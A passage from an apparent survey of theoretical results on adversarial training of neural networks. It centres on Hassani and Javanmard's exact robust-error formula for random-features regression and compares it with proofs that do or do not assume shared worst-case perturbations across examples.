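$$M^2=\tau^2+\big\|\tfrac12W^\top\theta-\beta\big\|^2+\mu^2\|\theta\|^2 ,$$

and the robust error is

$$M^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\;\varepsilon M\|J\theta\|+\varepsilon^2\|J\theta\|^2 .$$

The clean error $M^2$ is lowest when the slope $\tfrac12W^\top\theta$ is close to $\beta$, but a steeper slope also increases $\|J\theta\|$.

The inner maximisation has to be solved before Gaussian features replace the original ones. In the Gaussian model, moving $x$ changes only $\tfrac12Wx$, because the noise $u$ no longer depends on the input. An attack on that model would have an effect size of $\tfrac12\|W^\top\theta\|$, which omits the sample-specific part. This is only 71% of the correct value for random output weights, and it is zero when $W^\top\theta=0$, which would make the model appear completely robust. Hassani and Javanmard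 avoid the problem by calculating $\|J\theta\|$ from the original network and keeping it when they replace the features.

### From a random matrix to five numbers

The last step uses the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, a strengthened form of an inequality by Yehoram Gordon. It applies to problems of the form

$$\min_z\max_u\; u^\top Gz+\psi(z,u),$$

where $G$ is a matrix of independent standard Gaussian numbers and $\psi$ is convex in $z$ and concave in $u$. In the limit, one can solve an easier problem instead:

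$$\min_z\max_u\; \|z\|\,g^\top u+\|u\|\,h^\top z+\psi(z,u),$$

in which two independent Gaussian vectors $g$ and $h$ take the place of the matrix. (These $g$ and $u$ are new variables, not the features and noise above.) For 300 examples and 900 neurons, this reduces 270,000 random numbers to 1,200.

In robust regression, $z$ measures how far the output weights are from their ideal values, and $u$ has one entry per training example. The common penalty is needed because the theorem requires $\psi$ to be independent of $G$. Each separate effect size $\|W^\top D(x_i)\theta\|$ depends on the training input $x_i$, so keeping all $n$ of them would make the penalty depend on the random data. The common value $\|J\theta\|$ depends only on the hidden weights, which are random but independent of the data.

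In linear regression, every example has exactly the same effect size, so this difficulty doesn't arise. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani had already solved that case with the same theorem. Their loss is the special case in which $J$ is the identity and the features are pure noise.

The easier problem depends on its vectors mainly through their lengths and a few averages. Hassani and Javanmard reduce it to an optimisation over five numbers, two of them minimised and three maximised, which a computer can solve quickly. Its solution gives the limits of $M$ and of $t=\varepsilon\|J\theta\|/M$, the ratio of the common penalty to the typical residual. The robust error converges to

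$$M^2\Big(1+2\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\;t+t^2\Big).$$

The clean error $M^2$ comes from the error of the best possible output weights and the distance between those weights and the trained ones. The first of these falls with width. Their formula gives the best weights an error of about 0.145 beyond the label noise with three neurons per dimension, and 0.012 with 30. So if a wider network has a higher robust error, the cause must be the weights that training finds.

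### When more neurons hurt

Hassani and Javanmard compared the formula with gradient descent on the original robust loss, using $d=100$, $n=300$ and a noise variance of 0.5. The simulated errors matched the predicted curves closely.

The simulations show that the approximation is much better than the proof's error bounds suggest. At such sizes, the bounds are too loose to be informative. Ignoring constants, the bound on the share of exceptional examples is 80% at $d=100$ and still 34% at $d=1{,}000{,}000$, and the bound on the error from switching neurons is larger than 1 in both cases.

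With almost no perturbation, the error follows a double descent curve. It peaks when the network has as many neurons as there are training examples, then falls again, and is lowest for infinitely wide networks. With perturbation budgets of 1 and 2, extra neurons increase the robust error.

The formula also covers cases that would be slow to simulate. With three examples per input dimension, Hassani and Javanmard found:

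- Without label noise and with budgets up to 0.5, the best network has more neurons than examples, but only up to a point. Beyond that width the robust error rises. The same happens with a noise variance of 0.5 and budgets up to 0.05.
- The peak in the robust error moves from $N=n$ to larger widths as the budget grows.
- With budgets of 1 or more, the robust error first rises with width and then falls, but never returns to its value for very narrow networks.

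More data does not remove the harm. With a budget of 0.1 and 100 or 1,000 examples per dimension, the robust error in some settings rises with $N/n$ over the whole plotted range. In other settings with at least ten examples per dimension, the best network has fewer neurons than training examples.

These findings seem to conflict with work by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, who showed that a network can fit its training data exactly and still be smooth only if it has many neurons. Hassani and Javanmard reply that a robust model need not fit the training data exactly. Noisy labels contain errors that a smooth function should ignore, and a smaller network may have a smaller gradient because it can't fit all those errors. Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues found that wider image classifiers are often less stable under attack, though they also trained the hidden layers.

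### Worse than predicting zero

A model that always predicts zero has an effect size of zero, so no perturbation can increase its error. Its robust error is $1+\tau^2$, the variance of the labels. With three examples per dimension and a budget of 1 or more, the adversarially trained network has a higher robust error than this at every width and noise level that Hassani and Javanmard plot, a result they call somewhat surprising.

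Part of the explanation is that such budgets leave little to gain. Start from zero output weights and take a small step. To first order, the robust error changes by

$$-\,\beta\cdot W^\top\theta+2\varepsilon\,\|J\theta\|\;\mathbb E|y| .$$

Since $\|J\theta\|$ is at least $\tfrac12\|W^\top\theta\|$, the change can't be negative when $\varepsilon\,\mathbb E|y|\ge1$. The robust error is convex in the weights, so no network of this kind can then have a lower robust error than always predicting zero. For a noise variance of 0.5, this happens once the budget $\varepsilon$ reaches about 1.02.

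With a budget of 2, the trained network therefore could not have done better than predicting zero. With a budget of 1, the best possible robust error is 1.499, compared with 1.5 for predicting zero. Learning the target perfectly would give a much higher robust error, about 2.63, because an attacker can move the prediction by a full standard deviation of the signal.

The noiseless case is a fairer test because its threshold is about 1.25, which leaves room for improvement at a budget of 1. A very wide network that learned the target at half its true slope would have a robust error of about 0.90. The trained network's robust error stays above 1, so adversarial training misses a better solution that the model can represent.

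Because the network is trained on a limited sample, it does not return to zero. Some combinations of neurons correlate with the training labels by chance, and fitting them lowers the training loss by more than the common penalty raises it. Networks with more neurons have more such combinations. On new data the correlations disappear, but the effect size they added remains.

### Where the assumptions enter

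The Gaussian inputs simplify the algebra and also make the neurons' states only weakly dependent, which is why the effect sizes concentrate. Real data may come in clusters whose members activate nearly the same neurons. The effect sizes might then be similar within each cluster but different between clusters, so one common penalty would not be enough.

The linear target fits what the model can learn when the width is proportional to the input dimension. In the Gaussian equivalent, the features contain only linear information about the input, plus noise, so the network could not learn a nonlinear target. The analysis therefore leaves open how width affects robustness on tasks that need nonlinear features.

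The proof relies on the first layer being fixed because it treats $W$ as random and independent of the training data, both when it counts switching neurons and when it adds a new neuron to a trained network. If training also changed the hidden weights, those weights would depend on the same examples whose effect sizes have to concentrate. The number of active neurons and the length of their weight vectors could then differ systematically between examples.

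The Euclidean budget makes the squared effect size a sum over pairs of neurons, which gives the matrix $J$. With a budget on the largest coordinate, the effect size is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which no such matrix describes. A fixed budget of this kind also allows perturbations of Euclidean length $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, which equals the length of a typical input when $\varepsilon=1$. Such perturbations could switch a constant fraction of the neurons, and the linear formula would no longer hold. If the budget shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$, the switching argument would still apply, but the concentration of the effect sizes would need a new proof.

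## Which other proofs rely on a shared perturbation, and which do not?

Hassani and Javanmard's calculation requires the examples' effect sizes to agree, but not their directions. Some other proofs about adversarial training do use a shared direction, and some require no similarity at all. How much similarity a proof requires depends on the step at which it handles the separate search for each example's perturbation.

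### Linear predictors

In Sabelli's models, all worst-case perturbations lie along the weight vector $w$. The inputs come from two Gaussian classes, and each step of gradient descent uses a fresh example. The attack adds only a multiple of $\|w\|$ to the prediction, so the robust error depends on the weights through a few numbers, such as the length of $w$ and its overlap with the target. As the dimension grows, the error throughout training follows the solution of a system of differential equations.

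A short calculation for squared loss shows what the shared direction does during training. Take Gaussian inputs with mean zero, let $M$ be the typical size of the residuals, and write $\rho=\|w\|/M$ and $c=\sqrt{2/\pi}$. The gradient of half the robust error is then

$$(1+c\,\varepsilon\rho)\,\nabla\tfrac12M^2+\Big(\varepsilon^2+\frac{c\,\varepsilon}{\rho}\Big)w .$$

This is the gradient of ordinary least squares plus a ridge penalty (a penalty on the squared length of $w$), but both coefficients change as the model learns. With a budget of 0.5, the first coefficient rises from 1.4 at $\rho=1$ to 5.0 at $\rho=10$, while the penalty's strength relative to the first coefficient falls from 0.46 to 0.06. Sabelli proves a matching result for gradient descent on single examples and shows that if the ratio $\rho$ converges, the final weights solve a ridge regression.

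The attack also makes the learning rate harder to choose. In ordinary least squares without label noise, a small enough constant rate guarantees steady progress towards the solution. Sabelli proves that no constant rate does so under attack. This is probably because every example's loss gradient vanishes at the ordinary solution, whereas under attack the gradients of individual examples still move the weights even at the optimum.

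Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, discuss neural networks too, but their main theorems cover only linear logistic regression. With a budget of $\varepsilon$ on the largest coordinate, each worst-case perturbation is $-\varepsilon y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, and the inner maximisation disappears from the loss at once:

$$\sum_i\ln\!\big(1+e^{-y_i\,w\cdot x_i+\varepsilon\|w\|_1}\big),$$

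where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. If some linear classifier withstands every allowed perturbation of the training data, gradient descent with any constant step size converges to the direction with the largest margin under attack. An earlier proof required steps no larger than about $e^{-\sqrt d}$, which is below $10^{-12}$ for an MNIST image if one ignores constants.

One of their examples has two positive points, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac14)$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, and a budget of $\tfrac14$. Ordinary training converges to the direction $(2,1)$. The attack can cancel the first point's second coordinate, so adversarial training converges to $(1,0)$, about 27 degrees away. Convergence is very slow because the first weight grows like $4\ln t$ and the second like $4\ln\ln t$. After a million steps, the direction is still about 11 degrees from $(1,0)$.

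Even in this simple model, for any budget and any number of steps, Feng and Paudice construct a data set on which the loss is still above its minimum after that many steps. The gap depends only on the budget. The loss also rises at infinitely many steps. The shared pattern of signs probably contributes to this, because when a weight crosses zero, the perturbations of all examples flip together in that coordinate.

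Their evidence on neural networks comes from experiments and a toy model. It concerns sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. In ordinary training with step size $\eta$, sharpness rises and then hovers around $2/\eta$. In adversarial training, it rose at first, then oscillated while trending down to well below $2/\eta$. These experiments did not compare the perturbations of different examples.

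### A few relevant directions

In *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions*, Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (2025) allow the target to depend on several directions. In a multi-index model, the average label is a function of $u_1\cdot x,\dots,u_k\cdot x$, where the $u_j$ are perpendicular unit vectors and $k$ is much smaller than the input dimension. They assume that the label and these $k$ relevant coordinates are independent of the other coordinates.

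Under a Euclidean budget and squared loss, they prove that the best robust predictor needs only the relevant coordinates. Take any predictor $f$, and let $h$ be its average over the irrelevant coordinates with the relevant ones held fixed. The proof shows in three steps that $h$ has no higher robust error than $f$:

1. Make the attacker choose the perturbation of $f$'s input before seeing the irrelevant coordinates. This weakens the attack, so it can only lower the robust error of $f$.
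2. Forbid perturbations outside the span of $u_1,\dots,u_k$, which weakens the attack again.
3. By independence, the expected squared error of $f$ is now the squared error of $h$ plus a variance that is never negative. Dropping the variance leaves the robust error of $h$. The two restrictions make no difference to $h$, because it ignores the irrelevant coordinates.

The data model therefore implies a common subspace only for the best predictor. When $k=1$, an attack on that predictor only needs to move inputs along one line. When $k=2$, the attack directions at different points can be orthogonal. For example, the gradient of $x_1x_2$ is $(0,1)$ at the point $(1,0)$ and $(1,0)$ at the point $(0,1)$.

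Without independence, using an irrelevant direction can make a model more robust. Suppose the label is $x_1$ and an irrelevant coordinate $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. The predictors $x_1$ and $(x_1+x_2)/2$ are then both perfectly accurate, but the first has an effect size of 1 and the second has an effect size of only 0.71.

The theorem suggests using ordinary training to find the relevant directions, then robust training to fit only the output layer. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove that the number of extra training examples this approach needs for robustness doesn't grow with the input dimension. Once the directions are known, the inner search also takes place in $k$ dimensions. In their experiments, adversarial training of all layers could fail to find the relevant directions. When it fails, an attacker could use other directions as well, as in the random features model.

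### Perturbations built from the training data

Park and colleagues' relabelling experiment showed that a network can learn to classify ordinary images from perturbations alone. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced this kind of experiment. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way has reached 77% accuracy on correctly labelled test images. In two papers, three researchers explain this kind of learning by writing the perturbations as sums of training inputs.

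The first is Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*. It uses an implicit-bias theorem for nearly perpendicular inputs and the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a slope $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 instead of setting them to zero. After infinitely long training, the network's decision boundary is exactly the boundary of the linear function $\sum_k\lambda_ky_k\,(x_k\cdot x)$, with positive coefficients $\lambda_k$. The proof then considers attacks on this boundary instead of attacks on the network's output. For a target label $y'$, the perturbation is

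$$\delta=\varepsilon\,y'\,\frac{\sum_k\lambda_ky_kx_k}{\big\|\sum_k\lambda_ky_kx_k\big\|},$$

which is the same for every input apart from its sign.

That choice is exact for the shortest perturbation that changes a prediction, because the nearest point on a flat boundary lies along the boundary's normal. The shortest perturbation may not be the one that raises the loss most, since a network with a flat decision boundary can still have different input gradients at different points. The paper treats gradient-based attacks separately.

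The theorem's condition on the data is severe. For $n$ inputs of length $\sqrt d$, the inner product of any two can be at most $\gamma^3d/(3n)$. Random inputs with the dimension of CIFAR-10 images have typical inner products of about 55, so with $\gamma=0.5$ the condition allows only two training examples.

The second paper, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, drops the condition on the data and requires width instead. The hidden weights and biases are trained in the lazy regime, while the output weights stay fixed. For the loss $-y f(x)$, the width must exceed roughly $d^2$ times the square of the total training time. One-step perturbations are then parallel to

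$$\frac1n\sum_k c_k\,y_k\,\Phi(x_i,x_k)\,x_k+\xi_i .$$

Here $c_k$ is the slope of the loss on example $k$, added up over training. For a ReLU network, $\Phi(x_i,x_k)$ is the probability that a random neuron is active on both inputs. The formula holds because, in lazy training, example $k$ adds a multiple of $x_k$ to the weights of every neuron active on it, and the gradient at $x_i$ sums these additions over the neurons active on $x_i$. The remainder $\xi_i$ comes mainly from the random starting weights, and its length stays of order 1 up to logarithmic factors.

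The formula treats whether each neuron is on or off as fixed. Differentiating the infinite-width kernel gives one more term, from the small fraction of neurons that training switches on or off. This term is negligible for nearly perpendicular inputs, but for inputs 60 degrees apart in a network without biases, it is about a quarter as large as the corresponding main term.

### How much of each perturbation is common

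Only $\Phi(x_i,x_k)$ and the remainder depend on the example under attack. Kumano and colleagues don't separate the common part of the sum, but a bound in their appendix makes this easy. It shows that $\Phi$ stays within a limited distance of $(1+\gamma)^2/4$. Replacing $\Phi$ by this constant gives a common part,

$$\frac{(1+\gamma)^2}{4n}\sum_kc_k\,y_k\,x_k ,$$

and the deviations from the constant give a sample-specific part. For each training input, the deviation is at most $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$ times the constant. This limit is 1 for the ReLU, 0.33 for $\gamma=0.5$ and 0.05 for $\gamma=0.9$, so activations that are closer to linear make the perturbations more alike.

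For ReLU networks and inputs of length $\sqrt d$, one can also compute $\Phi$ directly. The random biases make neurons more likely to respond to both inputs, so $\Phi$ is $1/2$ for identical inputs, $1/3$ for perpendicular ones and $1/4$ for opposite ones. If the training inputs are all perpendicular and the $c_k$ are equal, the sum for example $i$ is proportional to

$$\tfrac13\sum_ky_kx_k+\tfrac16\,y_ix_i .$$

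After sign correction, the cosine between two such sums is $(4n+4)/(4n+5)$, which is 0.98 for ten examples and 0.9998 for a thousand. The learned part of the perturbation is therefore almost entirely shared across examples.

The remainder can still matter. With the loss $-yf(x)$ and training time $T$, the learned part has length about $\tfrac13T\sqrt{d/n}$ for perpendicular inputs. If there are as many examples as dimensions, the learned part doesn't exceed the remainder in length until $T$ is several units. A strong class signal makes the learned part much longer. In one synthetic data set that Kumano and colleagues use, the class means are $\mu$ and $-\mu$, where every entry of $\mu$ is 0.3. The learned part is then about $0.33\,T\mu$ at typical inputs of either class, and its length grows like $\sqrt d$.

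The common part can also vanish, for example when two positive examples lie at $p$ and $-p$ and two negative ones at $q$ and $-q$, where $p$ and $q$ are perpendicular and equally long. The sum $\sum_ky_kx_k$ is then zero. At $p$, the contributions from $q$ and $-q$ cancel, while those from $p$ and $-p$ have different weights and leave a multiple of $p$. At $q$, the same calculation leaves a multiple of $q$. The learned parts of the perturbations for positive and negative examples are therefore perpendicular at any width.

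The common part explains why a second network can learn from the perturbations. Each perturbation contains its target label as a sign, so multiplying the two removes the sign. Every pair of perturbation and label then pushes the second network in nearly the same direction, even if the labels were chosen at random. Kumano and colleagues prove that the two networks agree on a test input $z$ if both predictions are clear enough and a condition on their signs holds. With the loss $-yf(x)$, that condition holds whenever

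$$\frac{\big|\sum_ky_k\,x_k\cdot z\big|}{\max_x\sum_k\lambda(x_k,x)\,|x_k\cdot z|}>\frac{1-\gamma}{1+\gamma},$$

where $x$ ranges over the training inputs and $z$, and $\lambda$ lies between 0.34 and 1. This is exactly the requirement that the common part outweigh the largest possible sample-specific part. In their experiments on Gaussian data, a width of about 100 was enough for the two networks to agree, far below the width in the theorem.

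### One bound for every input

*Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025) studies deep networks with random weights. It uses mean field theory, which treats the inputs to each neuron in a wide layer as Gaussian. The paper makes no assumption about the data and doesn't compare perturbation directions. Its adversarial loss is the largest change in the output that a perturbation within the budget can cause. This loss doesn't involve labels, so there is no sign to correct.

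Hassani and Javanmard hold the weights fixed and average over Gaussian inputs. Kumano and colleagues don't need the assumption about data because they hold the input fixed and average over the network's random weights. Their upper bound doesn't depend on the input, so it limits every example's effect size by the same number. The bound alone doesn't make the effect sizes equal, although the bounds were tight in their experiments.

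They use the bounds to follow the weights through the start of adversarial training. In a network of depth $H$ and width $N$, a measure of the network's capacity after time $t$ is of order

$$H-\frac{tH^2}{N}.$$

Ignoring constants, the network has lost half its capacity by $t=N/(2H)$. With ten layers, this time is 5 at width 100 and 50 at width 1,000. Greater width therefore preserves capacity for longer, whereas doubling the depth halves the time, even though it raises the initial capacity. They also prove that deep, narrow networks without shortcut connections can't be trained adversarially, even from carefully chosen starting weights, because their gradients vanish.

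The theory covers only the early stage of training, while the weights still behave like random ones. In experiments with fully trained networks, width still strongly affected robustness. The bounds can't be used to determine whether that effect comes from the similarity between perturbations for different inputs, since no step in the argument compares two inputs.

### Proofs that leave every perturbation free

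*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) does not rely on a shared perturbation, because its proof does not involve solving the inner maximisation. The proof requires only that the loss is nearly convex in the weights for each fixed input. It allows any attack algorithm, which may perturb each example differently, and the perturbations may even jump when the weights change.

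Let $W_t$ be the current weights and $\tilde x_i$ the attacked version of example $i$. Let $W_*$ be the weights with the lowest robust loss near the starting point. In a wide network near its starting weights, the output is almost linear in the weights, so

$$L(W_t,\tilde x_i)-L(W_*,\tilde x_i)\le \nabla_WL(W_t,\tilde x_i)\cdot(W_t-W_*)+\text{a small error}.$$

The attack chose $\tilde x_i$ to raise the loss of $W_t$, not $W_*$, so the loss of $W_*$ on $\tilde x_i$ is at most the worst-case loss of $W_*$ on example $i$. Averaging this inequality over the examples implies that a small gradient step moves the weights closer to $W_*$ whenever the current loss under attack is clearly above the best robust loss. This can't continue forever, so at some step the loss under attack comes within a chosen tolerance $\tau$ of the best robust loss.

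The near-convexity has to hold at every input the attack might choose, and this is where width enters. For a ReLU network of depth $H$ whose weights stay within $R/\sqrt N$ of their starting values in each layer, the required width is of order

$$\max\!\Big(\frac{R^9H^{16}}{\tau^7},\,d^2\Big).$$

Halving the tolerance multiplies the first term by 128, and doubling the depth multiplies it by 65,536. For two-layer networks with a smooth activation, a width of order $R^4/\tau^2$ is enough, and the proof works without forcing the weights to stay close.

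Convergence to the best robust loss nearby is useful only if that loss is small. Gao and colleagues assume that some function in the space of the tangent kernel fits every allowed perturbation of every training example, and show that a wide enough network can approximate this function. For the squared ReLU, they derive an explicit width, which grows exponentially with the input dimension.

*Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) instead assumes that the training inputs are separated. Let $D$ be the smallest distance between two training inputs, all scaled to length 1, and let $g=D(D-2\varepsilon)$. For two-layer ReLU networks, the proof requires a width polynomial in $d$ and $(n/\tau)^{1/g}$. With $D=1.22$, which is typical of random inputs, and a perturbation budget of $\varepsilon=0.05$, the exponent $1/g$ is about 0.7. With the same budget, it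 rises to about 17 if the closest two inputs are 0.3 apart.

Their improvement has two parts, one of which is a tighter bound on a failure probability. Earlier proofs for ordinary training showed that the network is nearly linear in its weights at any one input, with a small probability of failure. Covering all possible perturbed inputs takes exponentially many points, and the earlier bound was too weak to cover them all unless the width was also exponential. Zhang and colleagues show that the failure probability is at most about $e^{-N^{1/3}}$, so polynomial width suffices.

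The other part is an explicit robust function,

$$f^*(x)=\sum_iy_i\,q(x_i\cdot x),$$

where $q$ is a polynomial close to 1 when its argument is near 1 and close to 0 at the values that other examples produce. Each training example thus has its own bump, and $f^*$ is nearly constant around it. No common direction is involved. A wide network can represent this function without moving its weights far.

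These theorems are compatible with the result of Wang, Mianjy and colleagues that lazily trained networks remain fragile, because the assumptions differ. That result applies when the weights move by at most a constant, whereas the limit in Zhang and colleagues' theorem grows with $n/\tau$. Zhang and colleagues also scale the starting weights so that the initial function vanishes as the width grows, which removes the random gradient that makes the networks in the earlier result fragile.

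### Long training with a fixed kernel

Fu and Wang extended the tangent-kernel description to adversarial training in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs* (2023). Robust overfitting is the loss of robustness on new examples when adversarial training goes on too long. In their analysis, each perturbation follows its own gradient for a limited time. They show that, with squared loss and an approximately constant kernel, very long adversarial training can produce the same function as ordinary training.

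A simplified version of the argument needs no similarity between perturbations. Suppose the attack multiplies the residual $r_i$ by a factor $m_i(t)\ge1$, which may vary between examples and over time. If $K(t)$ is the diagonal matrix of these factors and $\Theta$ is the kernel on the training inputs, then

$$\frac{dr}{dt}=-\Theta K(t)\,r,\qquad \frac{df_t(x)}{dt}=-\Theta(x,X)K(t)\,r .$$

If $\Theta$ is invertible, the residuals all go to zero. Integrating the first equation over the whole run then gives $\int K(t)\,r\,dt=\Theta^{-1}r(0)$. Putting this into the second equation gives a final function that doesn't depend on $K(t)$, so the perturbations change only the path and speed of training.

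The argument depends on how the attack behaves near a perfect fit. A search that starts at the clean input and follows the gradient of the squared loss stops moving when the residual is zero. A true worst-case perturbation still increases the loss there, so solving the inner maximisation exactly would keep training from settling at the ordinary solution.

### Perturbing the features instead of the input

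Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues recover a shared direction by changing the attack. Their *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) lets the attacker perturb the features that a kernel assigns to an input. A kernel predictor is linear in these features, $f(x)=\langle f,\phi(x)\rangle$, so the calculation for linear models applies without approximation:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big(y-\langle f,\phi(x)+\delta\rangle\big)^2=\big(|y-f(x)|+\varepsilon\|f\|\big)^2 .$$

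Every worst-case perturbation lies along $f$ in feature space, and every example has effect size $\|f\|$. The loss has the same form as Hassani and Javanmard's limiting loss, but it is exact for any data and any number of examples. Training then reduces to a sequence of ridge regressions.

Input perturbations need not line up even when feature perturbations do. For example, a kernel predictor can fit the four points $\pm p$ and $\pm q$, where the input gradients of the two classes are perpendicular but the feature perturbations share one line. For a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth $b$, an input perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ moves the features by at most $\varepsilon/b$. A feature budget of $\varepsilon/b$ therefore covers every such attack on the input, but it may greatly overstate the damage, because most feature perturbations don't correspond to any change in the input.

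### Exact errors or general guarantees

The proofs that assume more about the perturbations generally give more precise answers:

| Analysis | What it needs from the perturbations | What it gives | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabelli | One common line | Exact error throughout training | Loss depends on one projection; Gaussian classes |
| Feng and Paudice | One pattern of signs | Final direction for any constant step size | Linear classifier |
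| Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues | A small common subspace for the best predictor | Extra sample size independent of input dimension | Independent irrelevant coordinates |
| Hassani and Javanmard | Equal effect sizes | Exact error after training | Random hidden layer; Gaussian inputs |
| Kumano and colleagues, mean field | A common upper bound on effect sizes | Bounds for any data | Early training |
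| Gao and colleagues | Nothing | Loss close to the best robust loss nearby | Lazy regime; a robust solution near the start |
| Zhang and colleagues | Nothing | Low training loss under attack | Lazy regime; separated data |

The convergence theorems allow the most varied perturbations, but they cover only the training examples and the attack used in training. A network can have a low robust training loss and a high robust error on new data, so these theorems can't show the harm from extra neurons that Hassani and Javanmard found. An exact formula for the error does show it, but only in models simple enough that one number can replace all the searches for worst-case perturbations.
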